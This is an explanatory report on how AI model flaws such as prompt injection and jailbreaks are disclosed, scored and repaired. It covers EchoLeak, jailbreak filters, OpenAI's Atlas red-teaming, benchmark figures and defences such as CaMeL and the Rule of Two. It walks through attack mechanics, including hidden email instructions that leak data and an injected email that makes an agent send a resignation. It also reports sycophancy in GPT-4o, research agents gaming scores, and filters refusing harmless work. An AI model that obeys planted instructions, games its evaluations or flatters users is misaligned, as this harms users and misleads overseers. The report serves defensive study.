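NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this position. It publishes its own models, and under its policy most of their weaknesses would stay off the CVE list, leaving application developers to deal with them. But NVIDIA also makes software frameworks for running models, and flaws in those would remain fully eligible for CVEs.

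The argument depends on a comparison with SQL injection, where the fault is in the application that passes raw queries, not in the database. Developers can fix that fault by using placeholders for user input, but AI systems have no equivalent, so blaming the application identifies who should act but gives them no fix. The CVE list also contains a counterexample. CVE-2019-8760, which Spring and colleagues mention, is a flaw in Face ID that Apple fixed by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Apple published no details, but it evidently found a CVE useful for a flaw it repaired by changing the models.

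### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that reads an employee's emails and files to answer questions. In January 2025 researchers at the security firm Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data through it by sending one email, without the employee clicking on anything. If Copilot retrieved the email while answering a later question, instructions hidden in it led Copilot to put confidential details into a web address in its reply. The employee's software then loaded that address automatically, which sent the details to the attacker.

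Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace how three of Copilot's safeguards failed. A classifier meant to catch injected instructions let through an email containing them because the email read like an ordinary request to a colleague. A filter that removed outside links missed one way of writing them. Copilot's window could load images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft service that could fetch content from other sites. The second and third failures were ordinary programming mistakes that an engineer could locate and correct, while the first was a model's error about the meaning of a text.

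Microsoft handled the report much as Django's team would have. It reserved the number CVE-2025-32711 on 9 April, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). It then deployed a fix on its servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June. It knew of no attacks on customers. The flaw caused some of the trouble with scoring that Spring and colleagues had predicted. Microsoft rated it 9.3 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes.

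The fix closed the route by which the data left. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips that style of link, along with embedded images, from incoming outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using external communications in some contexts, though Copilot then misses some relevant information. These changes are to the application, as NVIDIA would expect, and do not enable the model to tell instructions from data. Reddy and Gujral warn that attackers can disguise instructions in forms that filters miss.

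The same kind of attack had worked on Copilot before. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a February 2024 flaw that let a phishing email make Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. Microsoft fixed it in July 2024, and Aim Security's researchers found a new way to attack Copilot within six months. In June 2025, the month EchoLeak became public, researchers reported a related attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which can read a user's Gmail and browse the web. OpenAI fixed it in early August. The stolen data was sent from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might not have noticed the theft.

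Another Copilot flaw, also rated 9.3, followed in October 2025. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025), an entry in a security firm's vulnerability tracker, classes it as command injection, but the short summary does not specify whether hidden text was the cause. The programmer Simon Willison had expected more such cases. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (2025), he counted a dozen products in which people had already found attacks of this type. He argues that they will appear wherever a system combines private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out.

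EchoLeak therefore fits Sinha and colleagues' scheme closely. Ordinary patching blocked a serious exploit before any known attacker used it, but other exploits of the same class remained possible.

### What the CVE list contains

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, built a system of several AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025. One part of the system proposes a classification and another criticises it. The system sorted each CVE into one of three groups: unrelated to AI, a traditional vulnerability in the AI software supply chain, or an attack on AI behaviour itself. It then matched that last group to a NIST list of attack types.

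Roughly 2,000 of the entries, about 1.57 percent, concerned AI. Two thirds of these (1.05 percent of all entries) were traditional vulnerabilities in the supply chain. The remaining third, some 670 entries (0.52 percent of all entries), involved attacks on AI behaviour, and reports of these increased from 2024. Several of NIST's attack types hardly appeared.

These counts are rough. So few entries concern AI that even a small error rate could distort them. A classifier that wrongly flagged one in 200 of the other entries would add about 630 false ones, nearly as many as the whole group of attacks on AI behaviour. The counts also depend on what people choose to report as CVEs. If vendors follow NVIDIA's reasoning, or researchers post jailbreaks on social media, a common weakness will hardly show up in the list. The low share of attacks on AI behaviour is therefore poor evidence that such attacks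 are rare.

The list of weakness types, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), has a similar gap. In 2024 its editors added CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, which covers products that build prompts from outside data in such a way that the model cannot tell a user's text from the developer's directions. The editors caution that jailbreaks, and instructions that arrive through untrusted third-party sources, may have a different root cause and belong under another type. The garage's invoice might therefore fall outside CWE-1427. Microsoft filed EchoLeak under CWE-74, the broad type for injection of any kind, according to the vulnerability database GCVE, so prompt injection flaws cannot be counted by looking up a single CWE number.

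In November 2026, 29 CVEs cited CWE-1427. One concerns DeepSeek-Reasonix, an open-source AI agent. The entry names the function at fault, lists the affected versions up to 2.52.0 and links to the code change that fixed the flaw in 2.53.0. It is as precise as Django's entry, and the flaw was again in code around the model. In another CVE, users could get the chat assistant in a product called REMS to reveal its hidden system prompt. That entry lists no fixed version.

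### Coordinated flaw disclosure

The main rival proposal addresses problems that CVEs leave out. In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) point out that people expect models to make some mistakes. One spam message that gets past a filter is not worth reporting, but an easy, repeatable way past the filter is. Many harmful behaviours, such as a hiring model's bias against a group that its auditors never examined, also break no security guarantee. Cattell and colleagues therefore define a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated intent and scope.

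The developer would state the intent and scope in an extended model card, a document that describes what a model is for and how well it works. For a malware detector, the developer might promise that it flags no more than one harmless file in a thousand. Someone who found a breach would submit samples, and the vendor would accept or reject the report. An independent panel would hear appeals and could examine the vendor's confidential data. The vendor's system would keep the samples of an accepted flaw and rerun them periodically, much as Django keeps its regression tests, in case a later version of the model brings the flaw back.

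Vendors write the cards, so the proposal gives them an obvious way to avoid reports. Cattell and colleagues give an example scope statement declaring that a model has no protections and that prompt injections are out of scope. They try to limit such avoidance by bringing a use into scope once enough people have adopted it, whatever the developer intended.

Supporters spent the next two years on practical proposals. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, presented a call by 34 authors for standard reports and better protection for outside researchers. The paper behind the call, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, also proposes coordination centres for flaws that affect many developers.

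In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) then built a reporting tool. They first compared 12 existing systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three accepted anonymous reports. The researchers found little sign that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw might affect both. Most forms asked only for the model's name, but developers said they also needed the version and how the user had reached it, for instance through a website or inside another product. After consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, they designed a form with six required fields that can send one report to several developers, databases and security agencies.

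In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) call their tool a demo and say that only a few organisations receive its reports so far. They have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

By 2026 the two camps were closer than their arguments suggest. FLARE-AI's reports are compatible with CVEs and CWEs, and the tool was developed with help from CERT and from MITRE, which runs the CVE Program. The CVE Program is changing too, but because AI companies may find software vulnerabilities faster than existing procedures can absorb them. Its *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* is a six-month trial for these companies, and does not settle how to number flaws in the models themselves. The two camps still differ over whether biased or harmful output belongs in the same system as security flaws, and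 over who decides when a vendor rejects a report.

### Getting a fix to every copy

A company that hosts its own AI product can deliver a fix faster than Django can. After Microsoft changed its servers in May 2025, no customer was still exposed to EchoLeak in the form Aim Security had reported. Microsoft published its advisory only for transparency, according to heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents*. Customers also don't need to do anything about a later flaw, according to Microsoft's advisory *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*. But some fixes have to reach users' own devices. For a Copilot flaw published in March 2026, STAR Labs (2026) lists security updates to apps such as Word for iOS.

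The drawback is that customers have to take the vendor's word that a flaw is fixed. Bishop Fox could check LiteLLM's repair with one timed request, and Django's users can look up their version number, but Microsoft's entry for EchoLeak gives no version number. Cattell and colleagues observe that users of hosted models usually can't see which version they are using, and that nobody can reproduce a flaw once the vendor has changed the model. Outsiders therefore can't compare the old version with the new one.

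Copies of open-weight models are hard to reach, so Sinha and colleagues suggest longer periods of private warning and coordination with more parties. Django's developers can't recall old copies either, but a site owner can install their patch and expect everything else to work as before. Someone who has fine-tuned an open-weight model would have to start again from the corrected weights, repeat the fine-tuning and test the result.

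Many of these people would never hear about the flaw. One of the detectors in the T-shirt example had been available for download since 2016, and the other existed in versions for several programming frameworks. Spring and colleagues found that tracking the detectors and their derivatives would take considerable work. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes that disclosure centres let organisations subscribe to tags, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3", one of its open-weight models. The reports would reach the maker and other subscribers, but not a company that had bought a product without knowing which model it used. Longpre and colleagues leave the problem of flaws that spread through fine-tuning for future work.

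Better notification would help only people who want the fix. A website's owner wants SQL injection fixed because the attacker is someone else. With a jailbreak, the attacker may be the person running the model, who can keep using the old copy.

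## The case for repairing models by continual updates

A company that runs its own model can replace it for every user within a day or so, and again the following week, with no old copies to track down. OpenAI and Anthropic base their case for repair on this advantage. Both accept that no single fix will stop every jailbreak or prompt injection, but they argue that a developer who finds new attacks early and keeps updating can make successful ones rare and expensive. Vassilev's advice at NIST has the same aim. Attack success rates have fallen substantially on Anthropic's tests, though much of the drop comes from filters around the model. On the one test that covers both companies, OpenAI's rate has hardly changed.

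### Repairs from fastest to slowest

OpenAI used the two fastest repairs within two days in April 2025. It had just updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began returning ChatGPT to the previous version of the model, a process that took about 24 hours, as OpenAI recounted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

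A change to the system prompt takes minutes and applies to every conversation, but the model may not follow it. The change can also disrupt conversations that were working properly. For example, if an insurer tells its assistant to distrust instructions in invoices, the assistant may also stop using the account numbers in those invoices.

A rollback replaces a model's weights with an earlier set. It reliably undoes whatever the latest update introduced, because the developer already knows how the old version behaves, but it also discards anything the update improved. It does not fix flaws that the old version shares, such as vulnerability to prompt injection, which all earlier models have too.

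Adding or retraining a filter takes longer, because the developer needs examples of the attack and has to check what else the filter blocks. The filter works outside the model and covers the subjects in its training examples. Its usual side effect is blocking legitimate requests. Anthropic accepts in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 that its computer-security filters will block some harmless work in exchange for a wider safety margin. Two months later it released Fable 5.2, whose filters blocked about 55 percent fewer requests in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the new filters are just as robust, which would mean that many of the earlier refusals added no protection.

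Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The training may take only hours, but the developer has to collect examples of the failure beforehand and test the result afterwards. The repair covers inputs that resemble the examples, and people disagree about how far beyond them it reaches. Further training can also have serious side effects, as it did in the GPT-4o update. OpenAI had added a reward for replies that users marked with a thumbs-up, and this weakened another reward that had limited flattery. The company's tests looked good and trial users liked the new version. A few expert testers thought its manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update.

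Larger updates bring similar trade-offs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model handled long conversations about biological weapons better than its predecessor, Opus 5, but did worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. As a coding and computer-using agent without its usual safeguards, it was the most willing of the models tested to help with legitimate security work, but also the least likely to refuse malicious requests.

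Retraining from scratch replaces all the weights and can remove a cause that lies in the training data. It takes months for a large model, so developers rarely do it for one flaw, as OpenAI's decision about GPT-3 shows. Instead, they wait for the next generation, which may have new flaws and must be tested all over again. Some repairs are easier to make before that training starts. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model until January to better protect its weights and improve its alignment standards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this a precaution and said that no incident had prompted it, according to HuffPost Greece's news report *Anthropic*.

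The slowest remedy is to withhold the model until a repair exists. OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October 2026, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its assigned scope, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Withholding a model protects the public from all its flaws, including undiscovered ones, but it also denies people the model's benefits and does not protect company staff who keep using it. OpenAI did better than with GPT-4o in that it found the problem before users did. But it still reached the release date without a repair it trusted, despite having one of the largest repair efforts in the industry.

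### Filters that learn from each attack

The idea of answering each new jailbreak quickly arose when promising defences kept failing. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, noted that attackers had publicly broken one of the best defences within hours of its release. They proposed that developers watch for successful jailbreaks and block the whole family of similar attacks after seeing one or a few, instead of looking for a defence that never fails.

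To test this, the researchers gave a language model one successful example of each of six jailbreak techniques. The model wrote up to 1,000 imitations per technique, and the researchers fine-tuned a filter on these together with harmless prompts. The success rate fell more than 240-fold for further attacks of the same kind and more than 15-fold for variants the filter had not seen, such as a request in Morse code when the example had used a different cipher. Refusals of harmless prompts barely increased. Another method, in which a language model wrote text patterns for the filter to match, also worked well against repeats of an attack but lost more of its effectiveness against variants than fine-tuning did.

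The researchers prepared the variants in advance, so nobody was trying to get past the retrained filter. They also assumed that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. Even if the developer can, the response comes too late when the attacker needed only one answer.

Anthropic does more of the preparation for its filters before an attack arrives. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, start from a "constitution", a list in plain language of what the model may and may not help with. It might permit recipes for mustard and forbid recipes for mustard gas. A language model writes examples of permitted and forbidden prompts and replies, which the researchers then have translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks. They train two filters on the results. One reads the user's prompt, and the other scores the reply token by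 token and cuts it off if the score gets too high. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the list and generates new examples.

The filters are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on nearly every forbidden question in a subject. Building a chemical weapon takes many steps, so a jailbreak that extracts one answer helps a beginner much less than a universal one. In the first trial, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get ten forbidden answers from a prototype, for a prize of up to $15,000, but nobody succeeded. One report seemed to have all ten answers because of an ordinary bug, which let the system go on sending up to 128 tokens of a reply after the filter had flagged it.

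The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a lighter version and tested it against 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks. The filters cut the share that worked from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. Refusals of ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and computing costs rose by 23.7 percent.

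Anthropic then invited the public to break a protected model during a week in February 2025. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people held more than 300,000 conversations with it. For five days nobody got the model to answer all eight questions. In the last two days four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The company points out that participants learned at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. It also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and then fixed the weakness. That is a fair defence of continual updating, but it also shows how much depends on the updates, since the unchanged filters lasted less than a week against a few hundred motivated people.

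In further testing, attackers got past both filters by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces or by having the model answer in code words. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two filters with one that checks the reply together with the prompt. Attackers found 2 serious gaps in the new filter in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old pair. But the new filter needed 50 percent more computing power than the pair.

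The researchers offset the cost by adding a first check called a linear probe, which requires almost no extra computation. As a model writes, it computes internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results to get a running score for harmful content. A small language model also examines the conversation, but only when that score is high, which happens in about 5.5 percent of traffic. Anthropic estimates that the complete system adds roughly 1 percent to the cost of running a large model.

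In about 198,000 attempts over 1,700 hours, attackers found one serious gap in this final version and no universal jailbreak. They would have found about four gaps at the rate for the original filters, so an improvement is plausible, but the evidence for it rests on very few events. Experts working outside the prize programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

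Anthropic also ran the final version on a month of real traffic without letting it block anything. It flagged 0.05 percent of requests, which the company calls an 87 percent drop from the original 0.38 percent. However, Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of the systems lists the previous generation at 0.073 percent, and the drop from that figure is about a third.

These filters cover a few subjects, mainly weapons that could kill large numbers of people, where a developer can describe the forbidden content in advance. A developer can't do this for prompt injection, because the injected text may be harmless in itself. The insurer's assistant should obey "Approve this claim," for example, when it comes from a manager.

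### OpenAI's cycle for Atlas

Atlas is OpenAI's web browser. In its agent mode, a model reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf, and any page or email it opens may contain a prompt injection. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company tries to find these attacks before outsiders do.

OpenAI trained a language model to play the attacker through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's successes and adjusts its weights to make them more likely. The attacking model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model revises and retests the draft several times before submitting a final version. OpenAI expects to find weaknesses sooner than outsiders do because they cannot see the agent's full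 reasoning.

In one attack that came out of this process, the user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply. While working on it, the agent opened an email already in the user's inbox, followed the instructions inside and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

OpenAI next trains a new version of the agent on the attacks that still work, so that it learns to ignore them. The company also uses attack records to improve its monitoring, the safety instructions in the prompt and other safeguards. If outsiders start using a new technique, OpenAI can imitate it and run it through the same cycle. By December 2025, OpenAI had used the cycle to find a new class of attacks, and every Atlas user had received a retrained agent.

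OpenAI gives no figure for how far this update reduced successful attacks, so outsiders can't tell whether its repeated updates are catching up with attackers. It writes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compares it to scams and social engineering. David C of Britain's NCSC reached much the same view that month, but he concluded that developers should rely mainly on ordinary code that restricts the model. OpenAI has more confidence in making attacks take more effort with each update. Still, it advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need and to check its actions before it buys something or sends an email.

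### Success rates in the developers' own tests

Developers publish some of their test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 compares models from three companies on a prompt-injection benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The figures below, reproduced in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026), give the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

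| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the rate was 0.5 percent for Opus 4.8 and 0.2 percent for Opus 5, which came out two months later. Opus 5.5, released in September, matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in its card. These results are the best evidence for the developers' view. But OpenAI's rate barely changed from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, so frequent releases alone do not lower it.

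Anthropic also has a stake in a comparison with its competitors, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 offers little to check it against. VentureBeat reports that the card has one section on prompt injection, which covers known attacks on connectors, the links between a model and outside services. The section gives a robustness score instead of an attack success rate.

Safeguards around a model can matter more than the model itself. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, 31.5 percent of attacks succeeded against the model alone, and 0.5 percent succeeded with safeguards. Without safeguards, the rate for the older and smaller Sonnet 4.6 was 50.7 percent. The newer model therefore cut the success rate by less than half, while the safeguards eliminated nearly all of the remaining successful attacks.

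No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The headline overstates the result, because even if 1 percent of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a random set of 129 would contain none of them about 27 percent of the time.

Some earlier results were much worse, and attackers succeeded far more often when they could try repeatedly. In February 2026, Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 as an agent that operates a computer through its graphical interface. A single attack succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. VentureBeat reports that within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them, while the same kind of attack never worked in a restricted coding environment. Attacks on Opus 4.5 had succeeded within ten attempts in 33.6 percent of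 cases on a Gray Swan benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those attacks may have been harder than the ones in the table, so the two results should not be read as a trend.

An attack that succeeds only 0.2 percent of the time can still be cheap. If attempts were independent and cost one cent each, a fraudster would need 500 on average, or $5, to get a claim approved. The insurer's main protection would be that someone might notice hundreds of garage invoices with hidden instructions. The true success rate could also be higher, since independent researchers who design attacks for a particular defence have often succeeded far more than standard tests would suggest.

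### Automating the search for repairs

Continual updating also depends on how fast people can devise and test repairs. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave that work to AI agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, prompt injection, sycophancy and deception, and a small open-weight model to repair for each.

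Five agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on a failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a training method and applied it to the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A monitor rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. A separate program then measured the repaired model on three to five public benchmarks, whose test questions the agents could not see. If the model scored $s_0$ on a benchmark before training and $s$ afterwards, the method closed

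$$\frac{s-s_0}{1-s_0}$$

of the gap to a perfect score. An improvement from 40 to 70 percent, for example, closes half the gap. The program took the geometric mean across the benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve even one of them scored zero. It also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

The agents reduced all ten failures, including on an extra benchmark that Chen and colleagues had kept hidden from them. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the repair did not carry over to other tests. A developer who trains a model against a single kind of attack should therefore expect a narrow repair.

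Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, which covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The researchers had up to eight hours and no chance to revise, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

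Most of a failure can remain after such a repair. When the researchers compared versions of their system on sycophancy, the complete system closed less than 30 percent of the gap. They also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model, trying for a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result.

In the trial closest to a commercial product, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on repairing an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had found some 2,400 training examples that brought the model's score to 65 percent on an automated audit of all ten failures. The version that Anthropic released, after its full safety training, scored 72 percent. If this result holds up, developers could produce candidate repairs in days. But the researchers did not check whether the repairs survive extensive further training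 on other tasks, and they tested for damage to only a small part of the abilities people use such models for.

The method also needs a benchmark, and none exists for a new kind of attack until somebody discovers it. An attacking model like OpenAI's could supply examples of new injections, but other failures are harder to turn into a test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much safety research depends on judgements that are difficult to check, so automated researchers could produce convincing work with a serious error that neither people nor other agents notice. The developer would then mistakenly believe a model was safe and release it. Human researchers at OpenAI made a smaller mistake of this kind with GPT-4o, when none of the release tests measured flattery.

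## The case for limiting what the system can do instead of fixing the model

An insurer can assume that some invoice will eventually fool its claims assistant, however often the developer retrains the model. It can then focus on limiting the harm. Most of the limits are ordinary code, such as a check in the payment system that rejects any claim above $500 unless an employee has approved it. An engineer can read, test and patch such a check like any other software. In published tests, designs of this kind stop nearly all prompt injections, but the assistant completes fewer tasks, often about half as many.

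David C of Britain's NCSC recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's or organisation's level. The rule came out of a discussion on X between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. A company would not let a stranger who emails it use its payment system, so a model that has read the stranger's email should not be able to use that system either. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker can use every tool the model can, and to work out the worst that could happen.

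Taken strictly, the rule would mean that after reading a garage's invoice, the insurer's assistant could do only what the garage may do, such as submit a claim or ask about its progress. It could not approve small claims, which the insurer wanted it to do. Security researchers have therefore looked for ways to preserve such abilities without giving them to whoever wrote the invoice.

### Three dangerous properties and the Rule of Two

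Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns that an attacker can steal data from any agent with the three properties that made EchoLeak possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. One of his examples is a connector to GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. It let agents read public comments from anyone, open private code, and publish proposed changes. An attacker could therefore post a comment instructing the agent to copy private code into a public proposal.

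Vendors have usually fixed such flaws by closing the route the data leaves by, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. Willison points out that this doesn't help people who combine tools from different makers, because no single vendor controls the combination. He advises them to avoid combinations that have all three properties.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this advice into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

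- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

The last property is broader than Willison's, since it includes payments and deletions as well as messages. An agent that needs all three should not act without a person's approval or some other reliable check.

Meta applies the rule to an assistant that receives a spam email telling it to forward the user's inbox to a stranger. The developer could let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, keep it away from real private data, or have a person check every message to an unfamiliar address. An agent's permissions can also change during a session. For example, it might browse the web, then lose its outside connection before it opens the company's internal systems.

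The insurer's assistant has all three properties, so under Meta's rule an employee would have to approve its payments. The rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't guarantee safety. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Poireault (2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to OWASP, calls both Willison's list and Meta's rule "helpful heuristics" and says that attacks have worked with only two of the properties present. For example, an agent that reads untrusted text but can't send anything out may still give its own user a false answer. Meta doesn't intend the rule to prevent such less serious results.

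### Two models and an interpreter

The Rule of Two treats everything an agent does after reading a suspicious email as equally suspect. Tracking which data came from the email is more precise. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never receives untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's output under a label, which the privileged model can use to refer to the output without reading it.

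Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich found a gap in this design and published a system called CaMeL in 2025 to close it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains the gap and the system with an example similar to this one. A user tells an email assistant: "Send Bob the document he asked for. His address is in the meeting notes Carol emailed me."

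The privileged model sees only this request. It writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python:

```
notes    = get_last_email(sender="Carol")
address  = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", notes)
title    = ask_quarantined_model("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. It fetches Carol's email and passes it to the quarantined model, whose first answer must have the format of an email address. The interpreter tags every value with its source and who may read it. It tags the address and the title as untrusted because both came from the email.

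Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with a policy. In this case, the policy always allows reading mail but allows sending it only to a trusted recipient. If Bob's address is on the user's list of trusted contacts, the email goes out. If not, the interpreter prompts the user for approval.

Suppose an attacker adds a line to the notes that gives the attacker's address as Bob's. The quarantined model may well return the wrong address. A system with only the two models would then send the document to the attacker, a gap that Debenedetti and colleagues found. In CaMeL, the interpreter prompts the user because the address is unfamiliar and came from an untrusted source. If the added line also tells the assistant to delete the inbox, the inbox remains intact because the program has no deletion step.

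The attacker could still change the title so that Bob receives a different document. To prevent this, the user would need a second policy, such as sending a document only to people who already have permission to read it.

### What CaMeL guarantees

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, give an exact definition with two parts. The first is control-flow integrity, which means the agent's tool calls stay within a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can affect which of the plan's existing branches the agent follows but can't add a new one. The second is that the system enforces a chosen security policy on every tool call.

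CaMeL is the closest thing AI agents have to a parameterised query. In both cases, the programmer or planner fixes the structure of the command before the untrusted data arrives. But unlike a database, CaMeL's quarantined model has to interpret the data and can misread the email, so CaMeL does not guarantee that the address, the title or a summary is correct. It also assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, which may not be true if the user has pasted in text from a website.

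The guarantee also depends on the interpreter, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found errors in CaMeL's. The interpreter tags a variable as secret when a secret causes the program to change it, but not when a secret causes the program to leave it unchanged, even though anyone who sees the unchanged variable can still infer something about the secret. CaMeL also restarts failed programs from outside the interpreter, so it does not track failures that depended on secret data. Over many restarts, the pattern of failures could reveal a whole secret one bit at a time.

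An attacker would have trouble using these gaps directly, because the privileged model writes the program before any untrusted text arrives, but the gaps mean the tracking is less complete than the design suggests. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL has no mathematical proof that its tracking is sound. They wrote a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, and used proof-checking software to verify that its interpreter keeps untrusted or secret data from influencing results it shouldn't, except where a program explicitly allows it.

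### The cost in completed tasks

Most evidence on the drawbacks of these limits comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated jobs such as banking and workplace messaging while some of the material it reads contains injected instructions. *AutoDojo* (2026) uses it to compare agents with and without CaMeL. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with and without its policy checks. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) did the same for the checks in their own system, which, like CaMeL, plans before it reads anything untrusted.

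| Defence added | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, with GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% |
| CaMeL, with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% |
| CaMeL, with GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% |
| CaMeL's policy checks, with GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| CaMeL's policy checks, with MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| SPA's checks | 53.0% | 29.0% |

In return, successful attacks became rare. With GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded 58.6 percent of the time without a defence and never with CaMeL. With GPT-5.4-mini, the rate fell from 6.9 to 1.8 percent, and SPA's checks reduced it to zero.

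Garby and colleagues' runs suggest that separating the two models provides most of this protection. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a step that would never appear in a program written for the user's task. Attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 completed runs with the policy checks off and in none of 588 with them on. The checks therefore stopped the last 1 percent of attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. That could still be worthwhile, since a real attacker would concentrate on the few attacks that work. However, the banking suite has only 16 tasks, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

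Tasks fail under the checks mainly because many useful jobs require an agent to act on outside information. A user who says "pay this bill" wants the agent to send money to an account number from an untrusted document, which a strict policy forbids. Girrens and Wang give the same explanation for SPA's losses.

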